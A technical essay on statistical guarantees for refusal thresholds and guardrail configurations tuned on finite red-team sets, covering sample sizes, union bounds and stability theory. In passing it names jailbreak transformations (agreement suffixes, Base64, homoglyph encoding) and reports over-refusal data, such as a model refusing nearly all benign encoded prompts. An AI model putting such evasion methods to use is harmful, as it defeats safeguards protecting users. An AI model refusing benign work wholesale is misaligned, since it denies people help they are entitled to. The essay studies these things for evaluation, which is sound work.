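# Generalisation guarantees for refusal thresholds tuned on finite red-team sets

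## Refusal thresholds, red-team sets and what a guarantee would say

A refusal threshold is a cut-off on a harmfulness score. In many AI chat systems, a classifier reads each prompt before the language model does and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more dangerous prompts. The system refuses every prompt that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest to the model, which may still decline on its own. Lowering the threshold makes the system stricter. Developers usually choose the threshold by trying values on a finite set of labelled prompts, called the calibration set. The harmful prompts in this set often come from red-teaming, in which people or programs write prompts meant to make the system misbehave. Some developers tune several thresholds, the wording of a guardrail prompt and a filter mode together, and the combination then counts as one configuration.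 After release, the system receives prompts that were not in the calibration set, and good performance on that set may not carry over to them.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measures the effect of one such threshold. Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies, filtered 970 prompts to a small open-weight language model. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the 720 harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the 250 harmless ones. With the filter at a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. One of them, about choking an opponent in judo, scored 0.88, while a harmful question about sniping a local politician scored 0.47 and passed the filter. No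 threshold handles both correctly, because the system refuses both at 0.47 or below, answers both above 0.88, and in between refuses the judo question and answers the sniping one.

### Two error rates, and why both matter

The missed-attack rate is the share of harmful prompts that the system does not refuse, and the false-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that it refuses. In a toy example, ten harmful prompts have scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.64, 0.43 and 0.22, and ten benign prompts have scores 0.74, 0.46, 0.38, 0.27, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

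| Threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Missed-attack rate | Benign prompts refused | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 (0.64, 0.43, 0.22) | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 (0.43, 0.22) | 20% | 1 (0.74) | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 4 (0.74, 0.46, 0.38, 0.27) | 40% |

Lowering the threshold never adds a missed attack or removes a false refusal. A developer who looks only at attacks will therefore always do best with a threshold of zero, which refuses everything and so misses no attacks in any sample.

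Something close to that happens in real models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four open-weight models harmful and benign requests on the same themes, once in plain text and once in homoglyphs (look-alike characters from other alphabets) inside a template announcing the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the benign ones in plain text, but 99% of each when they were encoded. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful encoded prompts and 30% of the benign ones. An evaluation using only the harmful encoded prompts would rank Llama as slightly safer than Qwen, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on what the prompt asked for.

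The false-refusal rate also depends on the benign set used to measure it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds of the classifiers guarding its Claude models. For one system, Anthropic chose the threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations. For a later two-stage version, it used prompts from internal red-teaming instead, and set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of them. It could do this because flagged conversations went to a second classifier rather than straight to a refusal. The 0.1% on WildChat and the 10.8% on XSTest are both false-refusal rates, but they are not comparable, because ordinary chat seldom comes near the threshold and XSTest consists of questions chosen to do so.

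### What a red-team set contains

Most sets start from base requests, which are plain statements of something the system should not help with. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak as a transformation of such a request. For example, the attacker might append a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with agreement, or rewrite the text in Base64. A red-team set may contain only the base requests or many transformed versions of each. Two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, supply base requests. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) merged the two and removed near-duplicates, leaving 876 prompts, including roughly 118 about hacking, 112 asking for copyrighted text and 15 about self-harm.

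Those proportions depend on which prompts were written for the benchmarks, and they can greatly change the overall miss rate. In the Jev experiment, the system missed 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts (0.4%) and 15 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts (7.5%). The overall rate of 2.4% weights each benchmark by its number of prompts. Weighting the two benchmarks equally would have given about 4% with the same classifier and threshold.

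Labels can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

### The question in symbols

Write $s(x)$ for the score of prompt $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the harmful prompts in the calibration set. The empirical missed-attack rate is the fraction of them that get through,

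$$\hat R_n(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i: s(X_i)<\tau\},$$

and the population missed-attack rate is the probability that a harmful prompt drawn from the distribution met in use gets through,

$$R(\tau)=\Pr\big(s(X)<\tau \mid X \text{ is harmful}\big).$$

The false-refusal rate has the same two versions, with benign prompts and $s(X)\ge\tau$. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) describe the developer's problem in nearly these terms, as passing as much benign traffic as possible while keeping $R$ at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. The developer can compute $\hat R_n$ but not $R$. Worse, the developer picks the threshold $\hat\tau$ after looking at the calibration scores. In the toy example, setting the threshold at 0.22, the lowest harmful score, is enough to get $\hat R_{10}=0$. When does a low $\hat R_n(\hat\tau)$ imply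 that the next harmful prompt, $X_{n+1}$, will probably be refused?

A guarantee depends first on how $X_{n+1}$ relates to the other prompts. Prompts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a weaker condition, exchangeability, which holds when every reordering of a sequence has the same joint distribution. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those are not independent.

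An example from benign traffic comes close to both. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) sampled 5,000 conversations at random from the traffic of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38%. Another conversation drawn at random from the same pool is exchangeable with the 5,000, but one from the following month may not be.

The set of 160 prompts fails the test. It contains ten prompts for each of 16 policy categories, and there is no reason to think real attackers spread their attempts evenly across those categories. Shuffling the prompts makes them exchangeable with one another, so a developer could calibrate on 100 and make a valid claim about the other 60. That claim would still not cover a new prompt from a real attacker.

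### Three claims a developer might make

Under the rule that sets $\hat\tau$ to the lowest harmful score in the calibration set, the next harmful prompt gets through only if it scores below all $n$ harmful prompts in that set. If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable and have no ties, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a miss is $1/(n+1)$. In the toy example, that is 1 in 11, or about 9%, although the empirical miss rate was zero.

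This is an average guarantee:

$$\Pr\big(s(X_{n+1})<\hat\tau\big)\le\alpha.$$

Under i.i.d. sampling, this guarantee is the same as $\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\tau)]\le\alpha$. The expectation is over possible calibration sets as well as the next prompt, a point that *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) makes for prediction methods in general. But a developer draws only one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold. If that draw is unlucky, the threshold's risk is higher than the 9% average across draws.

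A high-probability guarantee concerns the threshold actually chosen:

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of calibration draws in which the developer accepts that the bound may fail. With ten i.i.d. prompts, and a continuous distribution of scores, the population missed-attack rate of the lowest-score rule exceeds 10% in about 35% of draws ($0.9^{10}$). To cover 95% of draws the developer has to raise $\alpha$ to about 26%. Better figures take more prompts, and how many more is a matter of counting.

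Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee but not for this one. Suppose only eleven harmful prompts exist, and the developer picks ten at random for calibration and leaves one for the test. The average guarantee holds, with a miss probability of 1/11. But once the ten are fixed, so is the eleventh. In one draw out of eleven, the remaining prompt is the lowest scorer, and the system is certain to miss it. Any bound below 100% on the miss probability therefore holds in at most ten draws out of eleven. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, in general, the calibration scores have to settle near their true distribution, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. *Learn then Bet* (2026), on deciding when to intervene in the work of AI agents, gives the same warning.

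For a fixed score and a held-out calibration set, i.i.d. sampling is enough for a guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a bound under which badly unrepresentative calibration sets become very rare as the set size grows. Methods that train the scoring model and calibrate it on the same data can fail even with i.i.d. prompts, unless further conditions hold. The usual candidate is algorithmic stability, which means that changing one calibration prompt changes the result little.

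The worst-case claim is that the system refuses every harmful prompt. People often take a low reported missed-attack rate to mean this, but both guarantees are much weaker. A system with $R=0.1\%$ may fail every time on a particular prompt if that prompt is rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a theorem about prediction sets that, translated to refusals, also limits what a better procedure could promise. If a procedure guarantees a refusal probability of $1-\alpha$ on each individual harmful prompt, whatever the distribution, it must refuse every prompt, including benign ones, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

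The proof adds an arbitrary prompt to the distribution, labels it harmful and gives it a tiny probability. A finite calibration set will almost certainly not contain this prompt, so the procedure behaves as it would have without the addition, but it must still refuse the prompt with probability $1-\alpha$. Because the choice of prompt was arbitrary, the procedure must refuse every prompt with that probability. The theorem assumes that no single input has positive probability, which is an idealisation for text, since people do send identical prompts. The result means that a developer who wants a claim about each prompt has to add assumptions about how harmful prompts resemble one another, which sampling alone will not supply.

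### Runs and graders

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each prompt as either missed or not. Larsen ran his 876 prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters under 20 sampling settings each, and had a judge model label every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts changed label at least once. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word, 5–12% did. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to rounding differences on graphics processors and to the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. Many of the changes cancel out in the total. *SafeStart* (2026) describes rerunning seven models with the prompts in shuffled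 order, which changed the share of harmful responses by at most 2.75 percentage points. A change of that size would still matter to a developer aiming for a share of 1%.

Treating each prompt and its run as one draw accounts for this randomness and makes $R$ a probability over both. But calibration no longer matches use if an attacker can resubmit the prompt. In Larsen's data, among the cases where a model complied at least once in 20 responses, the median attacker would need two tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and for 83% of the 160 prompts at least one response counted as a success. The set's creators had reported 31% for a single response, but with a different judge, so the comparison is rough. If attackers get 50 tries, "missed" has to mean "missed at least once in 50" in both calibration and use.

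A person or program must also decide what counts as a miss. Cognetti and Krishnamachari detected refusals by keyword. When they checked 40 responses that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts, six contained nothing harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a single human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The measured rate also depends on the grader's cut-off. For one set of ratings from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only 5 did.

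Chouldechova and colleagues write the resulting bias as a formula. If the grader catches a share $t$ of real misses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everything else, the rate it reports is on average

$$R_{\text{graded}} = t\,R + f\,(1-R).$$

With a true rate of 1%, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.03$, the graded rate is about 3.9%, most of it false alarms. A grader with $t=0.5$ and $f=0$ makes the dangerous error of underestimating the rate, giving 1% when the true rate is 2%. Any guarantee calibrated on a grader's labels bounds the graded rate rather than the true rate, and more calibration prompts will not close the gap between them.

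## How many red-team prompts a threshold or a set of configurations needs

The simplest case is a threshold that the developer fixed before looking at any harmful prompts. Each i.i.d. harmful prompt then gets through with the same unknown probability $R$, so $n$ prompts in a row produce no misses with probability $(1-R)^n$. A value of $R$ that makes this probability smaller than 5% is hard to square with a clean run. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper limit:

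$$U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=50$, $U$ is 5.8%, so a system with no misses on 50 prompts may still miss about one attack in 17. Lowering $U$ to 1% takes 299 prompts without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. For large $n$, $U$ is close to $3/n$.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to runs with misses. After $k$ misses, $U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

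$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

Each miss raises the number of prompts needed:

| Misses observed | Prompts needed to certify 5% | Prompts needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The Jev filter missed 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts, which puts an upper limit of 1.2% on its miss rate if the prompts were i.i.d. draws and the threshold was set before the test. The i.i.d. condition matters here because 520 variants of a few templates carry less information than 520 independent draws.

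The minimum is 299 prompts, and a system that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. The chance of no misses in 299 prompts is 22% if the true missed-attack rate is 0.5%, and 74% if it is 0.1%. A developer who expects a rate of 0.5% and wants about an 80% chance of certifying a rate of at most 1% needs roughly 1,940 prompts, with up to 12 misses allowed.

A threshold also counts as fixed if the developer chose it on benign prompts alone. Anthropic's rule of refusing 0.1% of WildChat uses no harmful prompts, so a separate sample of harmful prompts could give an exact limit on the resulting missed-attack rate.

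### One threshold, chosen after seeing the scores

If the developer uses the scores of the harmful prompts to pick the threshold, a bound for one fixed threshold no longer applies, because the choice favours thresholds that happened to do well on that sample. One remedy is to use a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, including the chosen one.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is such a bound. As a function of $\tau$, the missed-attack rate is what statisticians call a distribution function. The inequality limits the largest gap between its empirical and population versions:

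$$\Pr\Big(\sup_\tau\big|\hat R_n(\tau)-R(\tau)\big|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The original 1956 Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality had an unspecified constant in front of the exponential. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2 but no smaller. Course notes from MIT state the result for any distribution, continuous or not, so it covers classifiers that give many prompts the same score.

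Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, or 6.1 percentage points for 500 prompts. If a threshold misses 2% of those 500, its population miss rate is at most 8.1% with 95% confidence, however the developer chose the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives the same margin for a single threshold fixed in advance. Allowing infinitely many thresholds does not widen the margin because neighbouring thresholds miss almost the same prompts, so their sampling errors are closely correlated.

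The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality is weak at low rates because its margin is the same width everywhere, although a measured rate near zero varies much less from sample to sample than one near 50%. After 500 prompts without a miss, its one-sided version gives an upper limit of 5.5%, compared with 0.6% from Clopper–Pearson. Certifying a limit of 1% this way takes 14,979 prompts without a miss. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a local version whose error adapts to how the distribution behaves on the interval of interest.

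A developer can avoid most of this penalty by committing to a simple rule beforehand, such as using the loosest threshold that misses at most $k$ of the $n$ calibration prompts. Let $t$ be the score below which a share $\alpha$ of all harmful prompts fall. The rule fails only if the chosen threshold is above $t$, which can happen only if $k$ or fewer calibration prompts score below $t$. The number scoring below $t$ is binomial with rate $\alpha$, so the failure probability is the same binomial sum as in Clopper–Pearson. With 500 prompts and a target of 3%, the developer can loosen the threshold until it misses 8. The lowest-score rule is the case $k=0$, which is why ten prompts gave a limit of 26%.

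### A finite list of configurations

Guardrail prompts and filter modes can't be ordered on a single scale as thresholds can. If the developer listed $N$ configurations before seeing the calibration data, the union bound still applies. The probability that at least one of $N$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/N$ keeps the total at most $\delta$. For 48 configurations and 95% confidence, each bound may fail with probability 0.05/48, or about 0.1%. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% then takes 684 prompts without a miss, compared with 299 for a single configuration.

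The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the number of configurations. A list of 4,800 configurations needs 1,142 prompts, and a list of a million needs 1,673.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a selection procedure. For each configuration, the developer tests the hypothesis that its missed-attack rate exceeds $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of misses if the rate were exactly $\alpha$, and the configuration passes if its p-value is at most $\delta/N$. With 684 prompts and $\alpha$ set to 1%, a configuration with no misses has a p-value of 0.00103 and just passes, while one with a single miss has a p-value of 0.008 and fails.

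With probability at least $1-\delta$, every configuration that passed meets the target. The developer may therefore pick any of them, for instance the one with the fewest false refusals, and may use the same data to pick it. If none passes, the procedure returns no configuration. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the underlying model, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also notes. A poor classifier will pass fewer tests or refuse more benign prompts.

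Testing configurations in an order fixed in advance can remove the factor $N$. The developer starts with the most promising configuration, tests each one at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. To pass any bad configuration, the procedure has to pass the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. So 299 clean prompts can be enough even for a long list, provided every configuration tested before the chosen one also passes. However, one unlucky early result ends the search. Thresholds have a natural order, from strict to loose. For configurations without one, such as instructions in a prompt, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data.

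The same method can also cap the false-refusal rate. Each configuration then has one p-value per limit, and the larger of the two has to pass. In an image-classification test with two such limits and 8,000 calibration images, one version of the procedure broke a limit in 10% of runs when $\delta$ was 10%, which is the maximum allowed. The paper also reports results for bounds that cover every setting at once and calls their practical performance "quite poor", because bounding every setting is harder than the selection requires.

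Some search spaces contain too many configurations for a bound based on their number, $N$, to be useful. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bounds instead count the different ways a family of settings can divide $n$ prompts into refused and answered, which for a single threshold is only $n+1$. The VC dimension $d$ of a family is the largest number of prompts it can divide in every possible way. The count is then at most about $(en/d)^d$, and the margin shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$. PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer favour some configurations through weights fixed in advance. In the simplest case, the bound for a configuration with weight $P(c)$ is allowed to fail with probability $\delta P(c)$, so $\ln(1/P(c))$ replaces $\ln N$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $50{,}000^{100}$ guardrail prompts of 100 tokens. If all of them have equal weight, certifying a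 failure rate of at most 1% takes about 108,000 red-team prompts with no failures. If the weights came from a language model that gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of one in ten, about 23,000 would be enough. The general version covers configurations picked at random from a distribution $Q$, and the number of prompts it needs depends on how far $Q$ departs from the original weights.

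### A search over 48 guardrails

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes a small student project that searched a list of this kind. The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. Four safety instructions, two about jailbreaks and two about malware, could each be on or off, giving 16 combinations. A classifier scored the prompt and reply together in one of three modes: "none" blocked nothing, "mild" replaced replies scoring at least 0.5 with a refusal, and "strict" replaced those scoring at least 0.8. In total there were 16 × 3 = 48 configurations.

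Abdulkadir ran each configuration on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 benign ones. He then used Optuna, a library that chooses each trial based on earlier results, to search the same configurations in 24 trials with 10 prompts per dataset, and re-scored the best five on all 50 prompts per dataset. He reports that the search matched the best configurations from the full grid with about a tenth of the evaluations. The search used 720 evaluations, a tenth of the grid's 7,200, but re-scoring added another 750.

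With 48 configurations, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a simultaneous 95% margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 48/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is about 27 points at $n=50$ and about 61 points at $n=10$. Covering all three datasets at once raises the first figure to 29. The published table lists 47 configurations, with these ranges:

| Prompts | Lowest share of replies graded harmful | Highest | Difference |
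|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 38% | 60% | 22 points |
| Jailbreak | 88% | 100% | 12 points |
| Benign | 16% | 54% | 38 points |

Two configurations' intervals overlap unless their rates differ by more than twice the margin, which is about 55 points at $n=50$, and no two configurations differ by that much. Hoeffding's inequality is loose, especially for the jailbreak rates near 100%, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect smaller differences because every configuration was tested on the same prompts. But the published totals do not support a ranking of the 48 configurations. Abdulkadir writes that combining instructions with a filter improves benign behaviour, but the mild filter scored 22% both with all four instructions and with none. A margin of 5 points would have required 1,513 prompts per dataset.

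The ten-prompt trials are much less informative. Even if a configuration had produced no harmful replies to ten malware prompts, the exact binomial upper limit on its harmful-reply rate, adjusted for 48 configurations, would be 50%.

The margin holds for all 48 configurations at once, so it remains valid even though Optuna used earlier scores to choose which ones to test. The order of the search and when it stops do not matter either. The correction must count all 48 configurations, not just the 24 trials, because the data determined which configurations those trials tested. This argument does not cover a search that writes new guardrail prompts in response to failures, because that search has no fixed list of configurations to count.

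The rates are also a flawed measure because the same classifier filters and grades the replies, so the system and its evaluation share any blind spots. Under the mild filter, every unblocked reply scored below 0.5, so none can count as harmful if the grader's cut-off is 0.5 or higher. In that case, the classifier must have flagged the refusal itself for all of the 44% of malware prompts graded as successful attacks under the mild filter alone, perhaps because it also reads the prompt.

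The names of the two modes are also misleading, because "strict" uses a cut-off of 0.8, which blocks less than the mild mode's 0.5. Without safety instructions, the strict mode still had a lower malware rate, 38% against 44%. That gap is only three prompts out of 50, and the model generated new replies at random for each configuration, so chance is a likely explanation. Across the 15 sets of instructions with results for both modes, the mild mode had the lower malware rate in ten, the strict mode in three, and they tied in two.

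### Targets that a sample cannot certify

Some targets are out of reach whatever results the developer gets. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies this for language models that extract names from text, fill in JSON records, answer factual questions or take multiple-choice tests. The models answer when a confidence score is high enough and abstain otherwise, and the target $\alpha$ limits the error rate among the answers they give. Kotte did not study refusals, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

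Kotte compares three bounds. Hoeffding's adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate, where $n$ counts the calibration answers above the threshold. Even with no errors at all, this bound cannot certify a target smaller than that margin. Empirical Bernstein narrows the margin when the errors vary little, at the price of an extra term that matters in small samples. The third bound is a betting test. It starts with one unit of money, bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is at or above the target, and certifies the threshold if the stake grows to $1/\delta$. With $\delta=10\%$, the formulas imply these minimum numbers of error-free answers, next to the exact binomial test for comparison:

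| Bound | Target 10% | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 141 | 701 |
| Betting test | 49 | 95 | 463 |
| Exact binomial | 22 | 45 | 230 |

In the JSON task, 360 of the 600 examples went to calibration, so Hoeffding's margin was at least 6.5 points. At a target of 5%, Hoeffding's bound certified none of the 22 combinations of model and confidence score, while empirical Bernstein certified 9 and the betting test 12. Across all tasks and four targets from 5% to 20%, Hoeffding certified 51 of 716 settings, empirical Bernstein 72 and the betting test 80. The p-value that *Learn then Test* recommends for general losses certified 94. The settings it certified exceeded the target on test data in 6 of 479 cases over five random splits, well within the 10% allowance.

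More data does not remove the other limit that Kotte describes. Let $\mu$ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and suppose it answers a share $p$ with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. Even if every withheld answer was wrong, $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$, so the system has to abstain on at least

$$1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its inputs. A model that is wrong 24% of the time has to abstain on at least 15.6% to reach a target of 10%, whatever the calibration size. This is probably why extra data soon stopped helping in the experiments. With Hoeffding's bound, the share of settings certified rose from 1.1% to 7.2% as the calibration share grew from 10% to 55% of the data, but only to 7.5% at 70%.

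A developer can always meet an ambitious target by lowering the refusal threshold until few attacks get through, but this causes more false refusals. In a fixed list of configurations, there may be none that meets the target. The lowest malware rate in Abdulkadir's table was 38%, and subtracting the 27-point margin still leaves more than 10%. If his prompts were i.i.d. draws, a larger sample of the same kind, graded by his classifier, would almost certainly fail to certify any of the listed configurations at 1%.

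## What algorithmic stability proves about a tuned threshold

The bounds in the previous section weaken as the list of thresholds or configurations grows, even if the developer's tuning procedure would almost never pick most of them. Algorithmic stability is a property of the procedure rather than the list. A procedure is stable if changing one calibration prompt changes the result little. Because no single prompt then has much influence, the missed-attack rate measured on the calibration prompts should be close to the true rate on new prompts from the same source.

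*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) traces the first results of this kind to work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s on nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new item using the most similar known items. The family of possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension, so counting gives no bound, but changing one example affects only the labels of items near it.

### Uniform stability and the expected gap

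Let $D=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ be the calibration set, $A(D)$ the threshold or configuration that procedure $A$ picks on it, and $\ell(A(D),z)$ the loss on a labelled prompt $z$, between 0 and 1. For a harmful prompt the loss is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it refuses. The procedure has uniform stability $\gamma$ if

$$|\ell(A(D),z)-\ell(A(D'),z)|\le\gamma$$

for every prompt $z$ and every two calibration sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one prompt. Bousquet and Elisseeff's own definition removes a prompt instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the constant at most doubles.

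The expected gap between the population loss and the empirical loss is then at most $\gamma$. To prove this, draw one more prompt $Z'$ from the same distribution. The expected population loss is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(D),Z')$, because the procedure has not seen $Z'$. The expected empirical loss is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(D),Z_i)$, where the procedure has seen $Z_i$. Write $D^i$ for the calibration set with $Z'$ in place of $Z_i$. All $n+1$ prompts are i.i.d., so exchanging the names $Z_i$ and $Z'$ changes no expectation:

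$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(D),Z_i)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(D^i),Z').$$

The expected gap is therefore the average over $i$ of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(D),Z')-\ell(A(D^i),Z')\big].$$

Both terms are losses on the same prompt, under calibration sets that differ in one place, so their difference is at most $\gamma$.

The formula is exact up to that last step. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the quantity average stability and notes that it equals the expected gap. Uniform stability replaces the average with a worst case, which is larger but often easier to calculate.

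### From the average draw to nearly every draw

The expected gap can be zero even if the measured rate is 20 points too low in half of all calibration draws and 20 points too high in the other half. A high-probability guarantee has to rule this out.

Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the gap between population and empirical loss using McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that changes only slightly when one of its independent inputs changes. Replacing one prompt changes the population loss by at most $\gamma$ and the empirical loss by at most $\gamma+1/n$, so it changes the gap by at most $2\gamma+1/n$. Over $n$ prompts, these changes add up to fluctuations of order $\sqrt n\,(\gamma+1/n)$. The bound is useful when $\gamma$ is about $1/n$, because the fluctuations then shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, but not when $\gamma$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, because they no longer shrink as $n$ grows.

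The range near $1/\sqrt n$ matters because many fitting methods have a stability $\gamma$ of about that size. For example, a developer might combine several classifier scores by minimising a smooth convex loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. Under standard conditions, this method has uniform stability $4/(\lambda n)$. A weaker penalty fits the data better but is less stable, and the best compromise puts $\lambda$ near $1/\sqrt n$ and therefore $\gamma$ near $4/\sqrt n$. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) gave the first bound that shrinks in this range as $n$ grows. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improved the bound's dependence on $\gamma$. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy,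 2019) then shortened the proof and removed a logarithmic factor.

All four bounds leave a constant unspecified. With every constant set to 1, $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, they come to the following:

| Bound | Order of the gap | $\gamma=1/n$ | $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $(\gamma\sqrt n+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 3.5 points | 175 points |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | $(\sqrt\gamma+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 3.5 points | 19 points |
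| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ | 2.9 points | 114 points |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ | 2.0 points | 29 points |

A bound above 100 percentage points is uninformative, because the gap can't be larger than that. The 2019 bounds are better in theory because they shrink faster as $n$ grows, but their logarithmic factors make them larger when $n$ is small. On these figures, at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the last bound becomes tighter than the 2018 one only beyond about 200,000 prompts, far more than most red-team sets contain.

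The term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ is the sampling error that even a threshold fixed in advance would have, and it remains when $\gamma=0$.

### Why a hard threshold fails the test

None of these bounds helps with a plain refusal threshold. In the toy example from the first section, the lowest-score rule sets the threshold at 0.22. Replacing the prompt that scored 0.22 with one that scores 0.60 raises the threshold to 0.43. A harmful prompt that scores 0.30 is then below the threshold instead of above it, so its loss rises from 0 to 1. That makes $\gamma=1$, and the bound on the expected gap is 100 points.

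Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, show that any procedure with yes-or-no outputs and uniform stability below 1 must ignore its data. If every loss is 0 or 1, a change smaller than 1 must be zero, so replacing one prompt never alters any decision. A developer can turn any calibration set into any other by replacing prompts one at a time, so all calibration sets lead to the same rule. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) likewise describes uniform stability as trivial for binary classification.

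Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid the problem for classifiers that apply a cut-off to a real-valued score. They smooth the error count, so that an item close to the cut-off adds a fraction of an error. This helps if replacing one training item changes the score only slightly. It doesn't help the lowest-score rule, whose threshold moved by 0.21 after one replacement.

A stability definition that allows exceptions for a few unlucky calibration sets is still too strict. Kutin and Niyogi describe a procedure that places a threshold between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, with the exact position depending on the average of all the examples. Replacing almost any example shifts the threshold slightly, and some possible input lies between the old and new positions. The worst-case change is therefore 1 for practically every calibration set, even though hardly any real inputs fall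 in that narrow strip. A useful definition has to average over prompts.

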